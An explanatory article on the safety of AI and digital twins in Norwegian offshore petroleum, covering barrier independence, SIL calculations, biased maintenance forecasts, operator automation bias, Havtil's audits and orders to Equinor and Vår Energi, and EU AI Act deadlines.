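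Software that advises operators can also come to control equipment. In *AI requires a holistic perspective*, Torleif Husebø of Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, warns that there is "only a small step" between software that optimises drilling and software with a safety-critical effect. Once engineers connect such a program to the drilling controls, a wrong drilling speed takes effect before anyone can reject it. Even without that connection, a recommendation has much the same effect as a control signal if operators always accept it.

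### How much protection is enough?

Havtil requires each company to set a limit on how often it will accept a given kind of accident, but lets the company choose the number. For example, a company might accept a particular serious accident at most once in 10,000 years.

Markussen and colleagues describe two limits that safety standards place on the calculation. A company must assume that a control function without a safety rating will have a dangerous, undetected failure more than once in ten years, even if it has performed well in tests. If a barrier depends on a person, the company should assume that the person fails at least one time in ten, and so claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk.

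With the best values these limits allow, the control function and the person together lead to an accident 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 times a year, or once in 100 years. The company still needs a hundredfold reduction, which has to come from an independent safety function:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents a year, or one in 10,000 years

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). The table shows the levels for functions that act only when something goes wrong.

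| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

A hundredfold reduction is the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. The company needs slightly more than a hundredfold reduction because the control function may fail more often than once in ten years, so it should choose SIL 2.

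The ten-year limit fits the standard's separate scale for functions that work continuously, where SIL 1 begins at one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. A company that claimed a lower failure rate for an unrated controller would be claiming a safety level that the controller's developers had never demonstrated.

These figures are less exact than they look because they describe only random failures of physical parts. Engineers have no agreed way to calculate how often software will fail dangerously, so the standards assume that strict development makes software failures negligible by comparison. Markussen and colleagues admit that this simplification is open to criticism, but they know of nothing better. AI makes the control function's failure rate even harder to estimate, partly because some AI systems give different outputs in repeated tests with the same inputs.

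Multiplying the three numbers is also valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose one in ten of the control function's dangerous failures comes from a faulty pressure gauge that also supplies the operator's screen and the shutdown system. Neither the operator nor the shutdown system will react to those failures, which happen 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 times a year. The accident rate is then about once in 100 years, a hundred times the company's target. Even if the shared gauge causes only one in 100 of the failures, the rate is about once in 900 years.

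Norwegian regulations require fire and gas detection, emergency shutdown and process safety systems to work independently of other systems. The requirement still applies if a company builds AI into them, according to Havtil's *Follow-up of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), a letter the regulator sent to operators and rig owners on 21 May.

### When no alarm sounds

A barrier helps only if something or someone activates it in time. Alarms usually respond when a measurement crosses a limit, so they can miss a forecast that is badly wrong while every measurement looks normal. Under conditions missing from its training data, a model may give a wrong answer without warning.

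Suppose a vessel is safe up to 100 bar. The true pressure is 105, but a faulty gauge reads 95. The twin uses that gauge and recommends letting in more oil and gas. The operator checks the recommendation against the screen, which also shows 95, and accepts it. A second person looking at the same screen would probably accept it too. A shutdown system with its own gauge would read 105 and close the inlet valve.

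If an emergency button works through software on the computer that runs the AI model, a fault in that computer can disable both the button and the model. Markussen and colleagues therefore don't count such an override as an independent barrier.

Automatic shutdown works well when a few measurements can define the safe limits, as with pressure in a vessel. Protection against a crane moving a load in a dangerous direction is harder to automate, because the same movement can be safe in one place and deadly in another. Where no simple limit exists, a person has to notice the danger from all the available information.

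Small errors are especially hard to notice, and optimisation can make them more dangerous. If a company normally runs a vessel at 85 bar and the limit is 100 bar, it has 15 bar to spare. If it raises the pressure to 98 bar because a twin predicts higher production, an error of 3 bar is enough to cross the limit. An independent shutdown system would still act, but an operator might see nothing unusual.

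Operators can sometimes check a twin against a model that works differently, such as a physics-based simulation. But two models that use the same faulty gauge can give the same wrong answer. The most useful comparison includes a measurement that neither model has used.

People can also lack information about the barriers themselves. Havtil (2026) describes how Equinor approved an acoustic measurement outside its quality range while preparing to cut into a well from the rig Deepsea Bollsta. Engineers often use such measurements to judge the cement around a well's steel casing. Equinor had not made sure that the people planning and performing the work knew the state of the well's barriers, and they made the cut when there were in practice no barriers in place. Havtil doesn't attribute the case to AI, but a digital twin that relied on a bad measurement could mislead its users in the same way.

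In response to an incident on 23 September 2025, Havtil ordered Equinor to review how it manages such well operations, including its risk analyses, checks and use of new technology. The deadline is 17 September 2026.

### From a biased forecast to a weaker barrier

A wrong maintenance forecast can weaken a safety barrier long before anyone needs it. Markussen and colleagues warn that companies may use AI predictions to justify less frequent maintenance or testing, which would leave dangerous faults hidden for longer.

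An emergency shutdown valve illustrates the problem. It normally stays open, so nobody knows that it has stuck until the next test or a real emergency. If valves stick at a rate of λ a year and crews test them every T years, the average chance that a valve is stuck when needed is roughly:

λ × T / 2

The division by two is there because faults start at random times, so on average a fault has been present for half the interval when a test reveals it. Suppose a company has 20 such valves and requires this chance to be no more than 1%. A biased forecast could then weaken the barrier as follows:

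1. Crews test the valves every year and replace worn parts while they are there. The records show one stuck valve in 200 valve-years, so λ is 0.005. The chance that a valve is stuck when needed is 0.005 × 1 / 2, or 0.25%.
2. Developers train a twin on these records. It learns the low failure rate but not that the rate depends on the yearly replacement of parts. Without that work, λ would be 0.02.
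3. The twin predicts that testing every four years will meet the requirement, because 0.005 × 4 / 2 is 1%. The company lengthens the interval, and crews replace parts less often.
4. The valves now stick at the higher rate. The true chance is 0.02 × 4 / 2, or 4%.

If the valve is the weakest part of the safety function, the function now reduces risk by a factor of 25 instead of 100. This raises the accident rate in the earlier calculation from once in 10,000 years to once in 2,500. No alarm sounds, because the valves are still open and production is normal.

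The next test may not expose the mistake either. After four years, crews would find an average of about 0.4 stuck valves if the twin were right and 1.5 if it were wrong. Even if it were wrong, they would have a better than even chance of finding one or none, which managers could easily dismiss as bad luck. Lengthening the interval to two years first would limit the risk while the company gathers evidence.

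Predictive maintenance is already common. Equinor, for example, uses AI to monitor more than 700 rotating machines through 24,000 sensors, according to Offshore's *AI helping Equinor speed up seismic interpretation, well planning* (2026). The company says the monitoring has made operation safer and more stable, which is plausible because continuous measurements can reveal faults that develop between inspections. As with the pump inspections in the assurance case, the safety benefit is clearest when the monitoring adds to existing tests instead of replacing them.

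### Can people catch the errors?

Companies often answer such concerns by promising that a person will supervise the system. Research on automation gives reasons to doubt that this is enough. Markussen and colleagues describe several ways in which supervision fails:

- Operators become complacent and assume that everything is fine.
- They show automation bias, which means favouring the system's answer over contrary evidence.
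- They lose situation awareness, their understanding of what is happening and what will happen next.
- When the automation fails, they suddenly have to work out the state of the process and take control at the same time.

Language models may increase overreliance, because a fluent explanation can make a poor plan sound convincing. People can also trust a system too little, especially after many false alarms.

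People check a reliable system less carefully, so better predictions don't always lead to better decisions. The made-up figures in the table show how a more accurate twin could let more errors through.

| | Errors per 1,000 recommendations | Share that operators catch | Errors that operators miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate twin, alert operators | 20 | 90% | 2 |
| More accurate twin, complacent operators | 5 | 40% | 3 |

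Much of the research that Markussen and colleagues cite comes from other settings, including automated driving and ferries. They don't report how often staff in petroleum control rooms or drillers' cabins miss a wrong recommendation. The mechanisms probably apply there too, but the strength of their effects is uncertain. The tenfold limit on human barriers is therefore a cautious rule for calculations rather than a measurement of crew performance, and a crew with little time or poor information could do much worse than the limit implies.

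Inspections provide more direct evidence from drilling, but they don't provide error rates. In a December 2025 audit of the Norwegian company Vår Energi, managers said they expected drilling crews to monitor the automated systems and step in when needed. Havtil noted in its report that earlier audits had found several situations in which the way automated drilling systems presented information kept crews from doing this effectively. More training can't fully solve that problem if the screen omits information the crew needs.

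Design can make supervision easier. Markussen and colleagues recommend keeping people involved in decisions and warning them when the system's information may be wrong. Operators benefit from knowing why a system made a recommendation and what it will do next, but in most cases they benefit more from understanding the well or plant itself, because they may have to recognise a dangerous state from raw measurements.

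A company could measure how well its own crews supervise a twin by adding wrong recommendations to simulator exercises. As with the pump failures in the assurance case, crews would have to catch 29 out of 29 errors to show with 95% confidence that they detect at least 90%. The result might still be too favourable, because people tend to be more alert during an exercise than at the end of a quiet night shift.

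### What Havtil found in 2025

Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), who work for the regulator Havtil, summarised what it had learned from audits, studies and meetings with companies since 2018. They found that most AI development projects did not adequately identify, assess and reduce safety risks. Some managers and developers did not know that they had to qualify new technology (test it against set criteria) before using it offshore.

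Many experts and managers told Havtil that their systems would be safe because a person would always be there to intervene. Yet projects seldom involved specialists in human performance. Developers tended to study one person using one system, although control rooms have several people working with many systems. When future users took part, they sometimes joined late or considered only normal operations.

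Responsibility for the models was also often unclear. Suppliers did not always tell buyers when they had changed a digital system, and sometimes neither side knew who would maintain it. A buyer could therefore test one version of a model and unknowingly rely on another.

Lootz and colleagues add that many models are right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time in tests. If a twin makes ten recommendations a day and 90% are right, it makes one mistake a day. Operators who catch nine mistakes in ten would still act on a wrong recommendation about once every ten days. Most of these mistakes would be harmless, but a company can't know which ones are dangerous without studying their consequences.

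The regulator also found no criteria for reporting AI-related incidents. Companies had reported none to Havtil, and Lootz and colleagues knew of no investigation of such an incident anywhere in the petroleum industry. The lack of reports and investigations is weak evidence of safety, because if a wrong forecast delays a repair and the equipment then leaks, the company may report the leak without recording the forecast as a cause.

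These findings carry weight because Havtil has had inside access to many projects, but they don't show how common each problem is. The paper doesn't say how many companies or projects it covers, and an agency that chooses audits by risk tends to see a disproportionate share of troubled projects. Lootz and colleagues also met developers who understood major accidents well and were keen to qualify their systems.

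Competition may explain some of the weaknesses. Havtil's *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry* describes companies that fear being left behind, and specialists who arrive from other industries with little knowledge of offshore hazards. One chief executive on the Norwegian shelf told Havtil that the biggest risk with AI was not using it. That view has some merit where AI would detect faults that people miss, but companies still need to find out what happens when the AI is wrong.

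Havtil's letter of May 2025 explained how existing regulations apply to AI and created no new rules. Companies must test systems in normal operation, under faults and in accident conditions, and test how people perform with them. The user's screen must make a system's limits and uncertainty clear. Companies must also document how developers trained and validated a model, and maintain the model and its data throughout its life. Where knowledge is weak, they must choose solutions that reduce the uncertainty.

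### Orders to Equinor and Vår Energi

Havtil moved from guidance to enforcement over the following winter, issuing two orders, both on automated drilling. It describes the systems as automation but does not say how much AI they contain.

The first order concerned Novos, an automated drilling control system. In 2022 Havtil told Equinor to set criteria for developing, testing and using it. Novos was then in use on five facilities, and Equinor later installed it on more rigs without completing the qualification. When Havtil asked about progress in September 2025, Equinor still rated the system as "ready for first use". Havtil's *Order to Equinor* (2025), issued on 19 December, called this a serious breach and required Equinor to show that Novos met the regulations before using it on any further facilities. The deadline for complying was 1 June 2026.

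The second order went to Vår Energi on 5 February 2026. The company had treated Novos and another drilling system, Drilltronics, as proven because the industry had used them since 2017. It had relied on the suppliers' own assessments and good experience elsewhere. It recognised that three other technologies needed qualification but had no process for this, so it used its general change management procedure. Havtil also found that the risk assessments did not clearly address major accidents.

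Havtil's *Vår Energi risk assessment and qualification of automated drilling operations* (2026) required the company to set criteria and qualify the technologies before using them, and gave it two weeks to present a binding plan.

Equinor rated Novos as ready for first use, while Vår Energi considered it too well proven to need qualification. Years of use elsewhere are relevant evidence, but they don't show that a system is safe on a different rig, with a different crew and other software connected to it. Neither order reports an accident or measures how often Novos makes errors, so the orders are evidence of weak checking, not of a dangerous product.

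Similar problems remained in early 2026. In *Kunstig Intelligens (KI)*, a presentation on maintenance from 12 February, Lootz (2026) listed unqualified AI systems, missing assessments of safety consequences and unclear plans for maintaining models. For systems that predict equipment failure, Lootz wanted companies to explain whether their data represent the equipment's real condition, how uncertain the results are, and how easily staff can spot an error. A company that had asked the first of these questions about its shutdown valves might have noticed that its failure records reflected yearly maintenance.

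### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will add legal duties for some of these systems. Among the AI systems it permits, the Act sets the strictest requirements for those it classifies as high-risk, including systems intended as safety components in the supply of gas, heating, water or electricity. A safety component performs a safety function, or endangers people or property if it fails.

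That definition is wider than the petroleum industry's idea of a safety system. Markussen and colleagues read it as covering AI whose failure could interrupt gas deliveries, since losing supply can endanger the public. Under that reading, a model that controls a gas export compressor could be high-risk even though engineers regard it as an ordinary control function. Lootz and colleagues go further and expect offshore AI generally to count as high-risk. The wording quoted in the DNV review supports this less, because it refers to safety components and does not mention oil.

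AI can also be high-risk when it is part of a product that needs an independent safety assessment under EU law, such as certain machinery or equipment for explosive atmospheres.

It is not always clear whether the Act exempts advisory twins. It exempts some systems that pose no significant risk and don't materially influence decisions, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task. A program that sorts maintenance records might qualify. A twin that recommends postponing a valve test is harder to exempt, because its recommendation is meant to influence a decision.

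A change of use can bring a system under the strict rules. If a company buys a digital twin to plan gas production and later uses it to decide when to shut a pipeline, the twin may become high-risk and have to meet all the requirements. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks and quality, test performance, control data quality and keep technical documentation. Users must be able to understand and check the system's output.

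These duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, took effect on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) explains. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| High-risk system | Duties apply from | Energy example |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed areas, including gas and electricity supply | 2 December 2027 | AI that protects a gas network |
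| Systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 | An AI safety component in a machine |

According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the delay was partly meant to give companies access to technical standards and guidance before they had to comply. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, confirms the 2027 date for the listed areas in *Digital Omnibus on artificial intelligence*. Other parts of the Act already apply, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The amending regulation also changed the EU's machinery rules, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes, so suppliers of AI for machines such as cranes need to check the amended text.

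Ringstad and colleagues argue that the AI Act focuses on threats to people's rights and society's values, which makes its idea of risk a poor fit for major accidents. This is partly fair, because although the Act covers health and safety, its requirements apply to the AI system, whereas a major accident usually depends on how several systems and people fail together. A gas company could fully document its digital twin and still connect the twin, the operator's screen and the shutdown system to the same gauge. On the Norwegian shelf, Havtil already requires independent barriers for such an installation, regardless of when the AI Act's requirements take effect.
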